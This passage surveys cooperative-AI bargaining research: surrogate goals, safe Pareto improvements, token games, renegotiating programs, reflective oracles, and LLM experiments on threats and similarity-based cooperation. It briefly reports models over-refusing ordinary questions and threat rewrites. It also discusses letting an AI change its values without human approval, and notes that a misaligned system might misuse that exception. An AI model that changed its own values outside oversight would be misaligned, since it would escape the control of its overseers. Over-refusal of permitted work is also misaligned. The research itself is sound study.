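The discount may have to be larger if Threatener knows something that Target doesn't. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) gives the examples of damage to the threatener's reputation and the reactions of third parties. Suppose Target knows that real harm would lower Threatener's payoff by 1, but thinks that burning the money is equally likely to lower it by any amount from 0.5 to 1.5. Half the time, Threatener would still prefer to threaten real harm. Target could deflect every threat by choosing a surrogate that lowered Threatener's payoff by 0.5 less in every case.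 But this would also encourage threats, because Threatener would gain from binding itself if Target gave in more than one time in nine, instead of one in five.

Threatener must also believe that the delegate cares about the surrogate. If Threatener doesn't believe this, it will threaten real harm. Target is then no worse off than before, because the delegate still responds to real threats in the usual way. Baumann notes that the best time to announce a surrogate goal is before adopting it. Afterwards, the agent has a reason to hide the goal, because anyone who learns what it cares about can threaten it.

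Observers often infer an agent's values from its behaviour. An agent that works hard to stay alive, for example, shows that it values survival. But a good surrogate goal shouldn't affect behaviour in ordinary life, so observers will see no evidence of it, as Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out. To reveal the goal, the agent could waste some resources pursuing it, or its designers could make its goals transparent from the start. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests a zero-knowledge proof that reveals the surrogate goal but not how the agent will respond to a threat.

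The agent can keep the surrogate goal from interfering with its other goals by choosing something very rare, such as a sphere of an exact size. It could also care about the sphere only when somebody makes it to carry out a threat. But the second option requires the agent to tell threats apart from ordinary trade, which is as hard here as it is for an agent that wants to rule out blackmail.

Threatener might threaten both goals at once to raise the stakes. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate with no upper limit, for example one where a larger sphere is worse. Threatener can then raise the stakes by threatening a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

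Groups are harder to protect with surrogate goals. A threat to kill Alice also puts pressure on her relatives, who want her to live. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, Threatener would need several acts to pressure them all through those goals, but could still do it with one threat to kill Alice. The relatives would have to coordinate on surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their original goals, and Baumann has no solution to that problem.

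Once an agent cares about the sphere, it has a reason to protect the sphere with a second surrogate goal, and might then add a third to protect the second, and so on. Threatener must lose slightly less by carrying out a threat against each new surrogate than against the last. If the loss fell by 0.1 at each step, it would reach zero after ten steps. Baumann suggests that the agent could commit not to change its values again. An updateless agent could avoid the problem without changing its values, by adopting a policy of responding to certain threats as if it had the surrogate goal.

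### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat just like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

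The researchers first had to correct the models' ordinary behaviour. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote prompts that produced more varied responses and told the models to ignore pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They then sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in.

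They compared three main methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as a model had answered the corresponding real ones. The researchers used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- A three-step scaffold asked a model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as a real one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.

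The separate conversations matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. In the last step of the scaffold, the model sees only an ordinary threat, so if the earlier steps work perfectly, its response must follow its usual pattern.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house full of cash. A model with a well-designed surrogate goal should behave in these scenarios as it did before it was given the goal.

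| Method | How closely responses to surrogate threats matched those to real threats | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much less closely than with the other methods | Just over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, more than 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Most closely | 9 percentage points |
| Three-step scaffold | Almost as closely as with fine-tuning | 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

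Fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding. The single prompt sometimes lowered them, most clearly for Claude 3 Opus, which refused more questions. Refusals were also a problem for the scaffold, because GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results. A variant that fine-tuned a model for the rewriting step also worked well. GPT-3.5 did better when fine-tuned on its own answers than when fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4.

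The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind today's, so the refusals and the weakness of simple prompting may be out of date. The scenarios were also easy in that each surrogate threat had an obvious real counterpart and the model could only give in or refuse. If a restaurant owner could also answer rumours with an advertising campaign, it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be.

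The experiment tested the delegate's willingness to give in but not whether others would believe in that willingness, because no threatener chose which threat to make. Small errors in that willingness could matter. If Target's delegate gave in to surrogate threats 67% of the time instead of 70%, burning the money would be the better threat only if it lowered Threatener's payoff by about 0.55 or less.

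### Improving a game without predicting it

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained originally. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives a simple example in which two parties that would otherwise go to war over a territory could tell their delegates to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. In Fearon's example of fighting over $100, the lottery would be worth $50 to each side and the fight $30.

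*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the concept for players who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each player would tell its representative to play the game as well as possible. The players can instead agree to restrict the representatives' options and give them different goals. They want an agreement that is sure to help even if they have no idea how the representatives will play.

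This is useful because many bargaining games have several equilibria, and players may disagree about which one to expect. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), Oesterheld and Conitzer call the problem of predicting the choice unsolved and probably unsolvable. Instead of solving it, they make two assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another:

- Players never use a strictly dominated action, meaning one that gives its player less than some other action whatever the others do. Removing such an action therefore doesn't change how they play.
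- Players treat two games alike if the games have the same structure, so that each player's payoffs differ only in their scale and starting point, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The new game is an SPI if each of its outcomes is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome of the old game, and at least one is better for someone.

### Playing for tokens

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a game called Chicken with Concede. Players A and B can each dare or swerve, and B can also concede. The table gives A's payoff first.

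| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it more. But conceding produces a total of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6, so both might gain if A could give B part of its payoff for conceding. They can't agree on an amount, though, if each expects the other to swerve, because each then expects 5, and no division of 8 can give 5 to both.

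The solution is a token game. Each player secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and then both reveal their words. The words have no effect by themselves, but the players have agreed in advance what they will do in the real game after each combination.

| What they wrote | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game | What they have agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
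| A "dare", B "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays it 3 |
| A "swerve", B "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays it 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays it 4 |

A payoff of *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5 in the token game, so the two games have the same structure if we ignore conceding. A player who would have dared in the original game should therefore write "dare". Neither player can do worse than in the corresponding outcome of the original game, and a player who is sure of getting 5 still expects 5. The players can agree to the token game without agreeing on who would have won.

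The agreement keeps some chance of a crash because removing it would change how the players act. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each dares one time in six in both the original game and the token game. If the payoffs for a crash in the token game were 0 instead of −2, each would dare one time in four.

Like an ordinary threat, a token game depends on a commitment that its players can't renegotiate. After both have written "dare", they would both gain by cancelling the agreement rather than running the 5/12 risk of a real crash. If they expect to cancel it, they will write "dare" more often. The game also depends on the players treating smaller stakes in the same way as larger ones. A player that maximises its expected payoff has no reason to treat them differently, but an AI system with humanlike habits might take more risks when the worst outcome is −2.

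### When a token game can help

Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out which games have such improvements when the players can also burn money, pay each other or trade with outsiders. Their results concern the outcomes that remain after the players rule out dominated actions. If one of these outcomes cannot be improved for anyone without hurting someone else, the token game must leave its payoffs unchanged. The formula that converts each player's payoffs is a straight line, so if it leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of that player's payoffs unchanged.

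If two players can burn money but not pay each other, a token game can therefore help only if at most one surviving payoff pair cannot be improved in this way. If such a pair exists, it must be the best surviving result for one of the players, and that player must have some other possible payoff. Burning money can let one player gain where the rules of the game would otherwise force the other player's payoff up too, so that the token game no longer matched the original.

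Payments help in more cases. An improvement always exists if no surviving outcome has the highest possible total payoff. Otherwise, an improvement requires that some player get the same payoff in every surviving outcome with the highest total, and that this payoff be either the best or the worst of several that player could get. Ordinary Chicken without the option to concede fails this test because three of its outcomes tie for the highest total, 6. The game passes if A's payoff for daring when B swerves rises from 5 to 6. A token game can then raise A's crash payoff from −9 to −6 without changing any of B's payoffs.

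An outside bettor can help even in ordinary Chicken. Each player writes "dare" or "swerve", but they agree to both swerve in the real game whatever they write. If both write "dare", each pays the bettor 12, which reduces the payoff from swerving from 3 to −9, the same as in a crash. Otherwise, they pay each other whatever is needed to match the original payoffs. The bettor pays in advance for the right to collect the 24. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, the chance that both do is 1 in 36, so this right is worth 2/3. The players split that price and gain 1/3 each, whatever happens.

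Such improvements exist in almost every game where the total payoff can vary, provided someone is willing to bet. But the bettor must be unable to influence the players, since it collects only if they fail to coordinate. The players also mustn't learn the price of the bet before they play, because it would reveal how likely the bettor thinks a clash is.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often the other methods work by generating 50,000 two-player games with random payoffs for each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The table shows the percentage of games in which each method offered an improvement, and who could gain.

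| Method | Any improvement | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and prefer the same improvement | Both can gain but prefer different ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives with new goals | 6.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Token game | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Most of the apparent fivefold increase in the usefulness of token games with payments comes from games in which only one player can gain. The other player would be no worse off but would have no incentive to agree. Both could gain in about 13% of games with payments and 8% without. Random payoffs may not resemble those in real negotiations, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

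### Commitments that outsiders can check afterwards

Giving representatives new goals helps only if others can verify those goals, which requires a kind of inspection that is very difficult to do on neural networks. Token games don't require this inspection. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), developed them as one of several commitments that outsiders can check just by watching what the players do. A court could then enforce the agreement, or a player that broke it could lose its reputation. The players can also play for themselves, without representatives.

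Their example is a dispute between two countries over a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim either the disputed part or the full passage, including the other's waters, and can send its navy or just make an announcement. A country does better by claiming only the disputed part, whatever the other does. If both then announce their claims, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10.

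No single outcome can give both countries the 5 that each may be hoping for. But if one claims the full passage with its navy and the other claims it by announcement, the payoffs are 8 and −1, a higher total than in any of the likely outcomes. In a token game, the countries can share this higher total by lottery, without paying each other. If one writes "navy" and the other writes "announcement", the lottery gives the first country the role with the payoff of 8 with probability 2/3, and otherwise the roles are reversed. Their average payoffs are then 5 and 2, instead of 5 and 0.

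Each original payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so two announcements are worth 3.2 to each country. If both countries choose to send their navies, the outcome should be worth −4 to each, which they can achieve by tossing a coin to decide whether both announce or both send their navies. The paper's table gives −5.5, which doesn't fit its formula. The lotteries must be public or use cryptography so that outsiders can confirm the result.

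The same paper considers agreements to give up certain actions. These are easy to check, but finding out whether any such agreement would be an SPI is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for all large games. Improvements are much easier to find if all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. One then exists whenever a surviving outcome could be better for someone without being worse for anyone. But a player can reveal this credibly only if others can inspect its decision process.

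### Programs that renegotiate

Even a guaranteed improvement on the default may not be a player's best option. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an SPI may beat one way of bargaining without beating every alternative. For example, Target might do better with a surrogate goal than without one, but better still by committing never to give in. One way to narrow the gap is to look for a change that improves on any strategy a player might choose.

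DiGiovanni and colleagues do this with renegotiation programs, which can read each other's code. Such a program contains a default program and works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other player's program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that would be at least as good for both players.
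4. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot gives their principals 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant might insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. With renegotiation, both could still make those demands but agree to fall back on the third slot if the demands clash.

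DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player would be at least as well off, by its own estimate, if it put its chosen program inside a renegotiation program. The player gains if the other program agrees to the same improvement, and otherwise nothing changes. The result doesn't require the players to have accurate beliefs about each other, but each must be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, for example by demanding more from any program that is.

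### Which improvement to choose

The players still have to propose the same improvement, which can bring back the original dispute. In the meeting example, each assistant might propose its own favourite slot as the fallback. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by having each program name a set of acceptable outcomes instead of one. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there would make one player better off without making another worse off. A program can adjust its set after reading the other's code. Without that adjustment, a player that added a modest fallback to its set might end up with it even when the other player would have accepted something better.

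Each player's worst payoff among the outcomes that waste nothing is 1 in the meeting example. Under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to fall back at least as far as these payoffs, so neither ends up with less.

If both agents in the 60–40 game demand 60 and then fall back to 40 each, neither gets more than it would have got by asking for 40. The fallback therefore gives the rival no new reason to hold out for more, so a player can add it without fearing that the rival will change its own set of acceptable outcomes to take advantage. The proof assumes that both players are certain of this, and that a player with nothing to lose by adding an acceptable outcome will add it.

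The guarantee can be weak. If any division of the 100 units were possible, the worst payoff without waste would be 0, so the theorem would protect the agents only from outcomes worse than getting nothing. That could still matter a lot if the alternative were war. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a stronger guarantee is impossible in general, even if the programs can renegotiate repeatedly.

### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

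Agents that expect an SPI may make higher demands from the start, even though the SPI itself leaves demands unchanged. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. In the 60–40 game without renegotiation, both agents get nothing if they clash. In the equilibrium where they randomise, each therefore demands 60 only a fifth of the time and gets 48 on average. If renegotiation guarantees each agent 40 after a clash, demanding 60 is never worse than demanding 40 and sometimes better, so both demand 60 and each gets 40.

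If both sides would have demanded 60 even without the fallback, it raises each side's payoff from 0 to 40. If they choose independently and are equally likely to make the high demand, the fallback helps only if both would otherwise have demanded 60 more than 20% of the time. An SPI is therefore safe only if it doesn't change what the sides demand.

Agents might respond by refusing to take part in an SPI with anyone who demands more because of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two tests for this. An agent passes the weaker test if it makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. The stronger test also requires that its demands not depend on whether it *expects* the other side to take part. Which test agents would use is an open question, and an agent's expectations may be hard to inspect.

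Surrogate goals might pass the stronger test if Target adds them before setting its bargaining policy. A delegate that already wants to prevent money from being burned has something to lose when it decides how firmly to bargain, so it has no reason to become reckless. If Target sets the policy first, the policy may reflect the knowledge that carrying out a failed threat will do no harm.

### Choices that come too early

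If surrogate goals work only when adopted before other bargaining commitments, an agent that hurries to commit may lose the chance to use one. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might mistakenly rule them out.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. The rule is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests letting the system adopt one without approval when it can't reach any humans, and thinks this exception would add very little risk. But a system that wanted to change its values for other reasons might try to misuse the exception. Developers could avoid that risk by building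 in a surrogate goal from the start, as Baumann proposed, but they would have to choose it before knowing who might threaten the system or how.

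## What a game theory of such agents must change

Standard game theory describes a game by its players, their possible actions and their preferences. The players and preferences stay fixed, and no player sees another's strategy in advance. Theorists usually also assume that players can reason without limit and correctly expect what the others will do. AI systems can violate all five assumptions. They can add players by copying themselves or building successors, edit their own preferences, and read each other's strategies. Two agents that try to predict each other by reading code can loop forever, however much computing power they have. Agents trained separately by different developers may share no expectations when they first meet.

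### Choosing programs instead of actions

Program games handle visible strategies and changing preferences by having players choose programs, which then choose actions. The rules specify what each program can read about the others, and editing an agent's preferences amounts to choosing a different program. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that the people choosing the programs face an ordinary strategic situation, so the usual tools of game theory still work. Analyzing the choice of programs also avoids the philosophical question of how a program should reason about a copy of itself.

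But a program game still needs a fixed list of original players with fixed preferences. It doesn't specify whether a copy or successor counts as a new player, or which of its many equilibria the players will reach.

### When other players are part of the world

An alternative is to have no list of players. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from the observation that players are no more special than rocks or clouds. In this approach, each agent models the world as a program that includes the other agents, so a copy or a successor needs no special treatment.

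Modelling the world is difficult when the other agents in it are modelling it too. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins otherwise. Suppose both players are programs that never randomise and can predict each other perfectly. If the first is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails, but the first would foresee this and choose tails as well. No pair of choices is consistent with both players' predictions. More computing power doesn't help, because the opponent has it too.

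A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Given a program that returns 0 or 1 and a number *p*, the oracle must answer yes if the probability that the program returns 1 is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

That last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more than 50% likely to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 50%, so the rule allows the random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer every question of this kind consistently.

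An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, action A is worth 0.8 to the agent on average and action B is worth 0.6. The agent doesn't know these values, but it can write a program that would simulate both actions and return 1 with probability (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2, or 0.6. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above 0.5, and takes action A if the answer is yes. If the actions were equally good, the probability would be 0.5 and the oracle's random answer would decide between them.

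When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, and any randomness in their play comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that for every Nash equilibrium, some oracle leads the agents to it. In the 60–40 game, where two agents divide 100 units and get nothing if both demand 60, one oracle would give A the larger share, another would give it to B, and a third would make each agent demand 60 a fifth of the time. Agents with the same oracle therefore have the same expectations, but the theory doesn't determine which oracle they share.

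### Learning what the others will do

Agents might instead arrive at shared expectations by learning. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this in 1993 for players who repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them after every round, and plays whatever is best given those beliefs. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using, the players learn to predict each other, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

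Such beliefs are hard to construct. Suppose A has a list of strategies that B might be using, and B has a list for A. A's best strategy, given its beliefs, may not be on B's list. B can add it, but that changes B's beliefs and perhaps B's best strategy, which may then be missing from A's list. The players need lists that already contain each player's best replies to any beliefs about which of the listed strategies the other is using.

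Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give the example of a small set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some chosen round, or until anyone defects, and defects from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. However, the set omits almost everything an AI system might do.

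Their general solution completes work that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published in 2016. It uses all the strategies that a program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. This class includes every strategy that an ordinary program can compute and the best replies to beliefs about the class itself. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half the time, although nothing in their design requires them to randomise.

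A second result covers players who don't know what game they are in or even that other players exist. Each player uses Thompson sampling. It picks a hypothesis about the world at random, favoring more likely ones, follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Over time, the probability that each player is doing almost as well as possible against the others approaches 1.

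Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such results. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that if the payoffs in a game such as matching pennies include a small random amount, two actions are almost never exactly equally good. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and players who don't randomise can't all predict each other and still act rationally. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because their games don't allow arbitrary random changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

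The solution requires all players to use the same oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It would be a strong assumption for AI systems from rival developers. Learning also takes many rounds, and an agent that can lock in a demand may do so before the first round.

### Agents that predict themselves

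The agents described so far predict the world but treat their own choices as separate from it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies embedded agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If two copies of one system play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each expects the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate.

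Such agents need a different equilibrium concept. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent does what is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its own choice correlates with the others' choices, and nothing that actually happens contradicts those beliefs. Mutual cooperation between copies qualifies, although it is not a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in a repeated game come close to such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and never rule out any of their own actions.

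The agents don't have to know at the start that they are copies. In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each is unsure whether the other is a copy of itself or an unrelated agent. Both defect at first, but each time their moves match, they become more confident that they are copies, and they start cooperating once they think this is more likely than not.

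An agent that starts with a 10% belief that the other is a copy reaches this point after a run of defections that an unrelated agent would have had less than a 1/9 chance of matching. If it thinks 5% of unrelated agents would never stop defecting, its starting belief must be above about 4.8%. Otherwise, both agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting belief because a world with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But a program that always defects would also match every defection, so an embedded agent that met one would eventually cooperate, lose that round, and learn from the mismatch that the other was not a copy.

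Like ordinary learners, embedded agents can also get stuck with false beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that is convinced any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it never changes and never finds out that it is wrong. Similarly, a Target that gives in to every threat never learns whether Threatener would have carried one out.

### Knowing only how similar the other agent is

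Agents may also cooperate based on much less information. Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) is a research agenda for a game theory of advanced AI agents. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the point that two AI agents may use the same module to make their decisions. A full theory therefore can't assume that players choose independently.

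In the games that *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies, each program receives only a number that measures how different the two programs are. In one example, each player submits a threshold, and its program cooperates if the measured difference is at or below that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, except that defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5.

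If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its program cooperates only 80% of the time, but the other program's cooperation also drops, to 90%. That player then gets 2.9 on average instead of 3, so it has no reason to lower its threshold.

Whether cooperation is stable depends on the measure of difference. If defecting against a cooperator yielded 5, the same change would raise the player's average to 3.08, and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. But if the measure also counted the gap between the thresholds three times, the average would fall to 2.78, and cooperation would be stable again. The paper proves a folk theorem that for any individually rational outcome, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium.

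More natural measures narrow the possibilities. Suppose the game is symmetric and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. Suppose the measure also treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals little when it is high. Then an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both. This is one of the few results that help agents choose among equilibria, but it applies only to symmetric games.

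The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, then let two networks take turns adapting to each other. In 26 of 28 runs, the networks ended up partly cooperating. The average payoff was −2.77, where full cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection gives −5. Without the first stage of training, the networks generally ended in mutual defection.

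Kundu and colleagues build similarity into the definition of equilibrium. A player considering a different strategy expects each of the other players to switch to it too with probability *b*. The result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, while at 1 the players choose the strategy that is best for everyone if they all use it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this kind only when *b* is at least 2/3. At *b* = 1/2, switching to defection yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, the same as cooperating. But switching to a strategy that defects half the time yields 3.125, so a player would switch. Mutual defection is an equilibrium only when *b* is at most 1/4. Between these values, the players cooperate some of the time.

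Kundu and colleagues also told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never above that. The researchers sampled each decision only ten times, and the models are weaker than today's best.

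The Gemini and Claude models responded to the similarity score almost regardless of what it was based on, even when it was random noise. Anyone who could supply a false score could therefore get such a model to cooperate and then exploit it, so similarity, like a promise, needs to be credible.

### Which of these ideas can be computed

Several of these results show that something exists without giving a practical way to build it. A "limit-computable" quantity is an intermediate case, because a program can produce guesses that get arbitrarily close to its value but can't compute how close each guess is. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, and so are the strategies in Wyeth and colleagues' main theorem.

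| Proposal | What researchers have shown | Whether a computer can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective oracle for all questions | A consistent oracle exists | Only as a series of guesses of unknown accuracy |
| Reflective oracle for certain finite sets of questions | It can be built from a Nash equilibrium of a specially designed game | Yes |
| Strategies with a grain of truth | Players approach a Nash equilibrium | Only as a series of guesses of unknown accuracy |
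| Meulemans and colleagues' universal predictor | A predictor exists that can handle worlds containing agents that use it | Existence proof |
| Programs that respond to a measure of difference | Cooperative equilibria exist, and neural networks can find some | Yes |

None of the idealised proposals specifies what an agent should believe when it runs out of time. Bounded proof search either finds a proof or returns nothing. Levine describes a more gradual approach called logical induction, which treats mathematical statements like stocks whose prices, between 0 and 1, serve as probabilities. The prices change as a slow process proves more statements. The one condition is that no trader who uses a reasonable amount of computing time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

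Suppose Target has read Threatener's program but can't finish analysing it. Target could use the current price of "this program carries out the threat" as its estimate of *p*, and give in if the price is above 1/2. But the condition on the prices applies to the long run, so the price may be badly wrong on the day Target has to decide.

### Which equilibrium to expect

The hardest gap to fill is explaining how agents choose among equilibria. Program games have many equilibria, each Nash equilibrium has its own reflective oracle, and embedded agents can sustain some outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. Fairness could narrow the choice, but agents may disagree about what is fair.

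*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky and get nothing unless their choices match. In a symmetric version, where matching on one composer gives the players 3 and 2 and matching on the other gives them 2 and 3, every impartial standard would select a coin toss. In the asymmetric version below, three reasonable standards select three different outcomes.

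| Outcome | First player | Second player | Total | Payoff of the worse-off player | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Impartial standards rule out some outcomes. For example, none would favour payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10. But two companies that train their negotiating systems separately could choose different reasonable standards, and the systems would then fail to agree.

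Punishment can make the disagreement worse. One method that Stastny and colleagues test trains an agent to cooperate until the other player departs from the outcome that the agent's own standard recommends, and then to punish. Two such agents with different standards can end up punishing each other, like the AGIs in Kokotajlo's example that define bullying differently. This method and another designed to produce cooperation both failed in the asymmetric games.

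Stastny and colleagues therefore propose agents that accept several standards and look for one that the other agent also accepts. These agents cooperated significantly more in the experiments, but others can exploit their flexibility. If the second player accepts any of the three standards and the first accepts only the one that maximizes the total payoff, they both choose Bach and the second player gets 1. The second player might have got either 2 or nothing by insisting on Stravinsky. Agents could also adopt rules for settling disagreements about standards, but they might disagree about those rules too.

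### Whether to keep equilibrium

Perhaps a theory of AI bargaining shouldn't assume that agents reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* calls dropping this assumption one of the most important starting points for a good theory. In the model, agents may have badly mistaken beliefs about each other's commitments until those commitments are final. They also don't need to share a decision theory or maximise expected payoffs.

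Rational agents do what is best given their beliefs, but their beliefs about each other can be wrong. Clifton divides destructive conflicts into those that can occur in equilibrium, such as wars caused by secrets or an inability to commit, and those that can't, such as clashes between agents that each expected the other to yield. If agents have no secrets, can make conditional commitments and can randomise together, there is always an equilibrium that avoids waste, so the conflicts that remain are mostly ones that equilibrium theory rules out by assumption.

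Clifton's second example of a conflict outside equilibrium is a Prisoner's Dilemma with an extra option to punish. One player might fear that the other will punish any program that cooperates conditionally, but not programs that always defect. That player would then submit a program that always defects, which rules out cooperation with anyone. Clifton considers this implausible, though not irrational.

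However, a theory without equilibrium has trouble predicting anything. In the 60–40 game, either demand can be an agent's best choice, depending on what it expects the other to demand, so a theory that allows any beliefs also allows every combination of demands. To narrow the predictions, theorists would need to explain where the beliefs come from, perhaps by studying how developers train the agents.

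Wyeth and colleagues partly defend equilibrium. They agree that a player has no convincing reason to start with an equilibrium strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who has seen an opponent usually choose rock should choose paper instead of randomising. Their theorems show that players can still reach an approximate equilibrium after enough experience. This supports using equilibrium to analyse agents that trade every day, but not two agents that bind themselves once over something irreplaceable.

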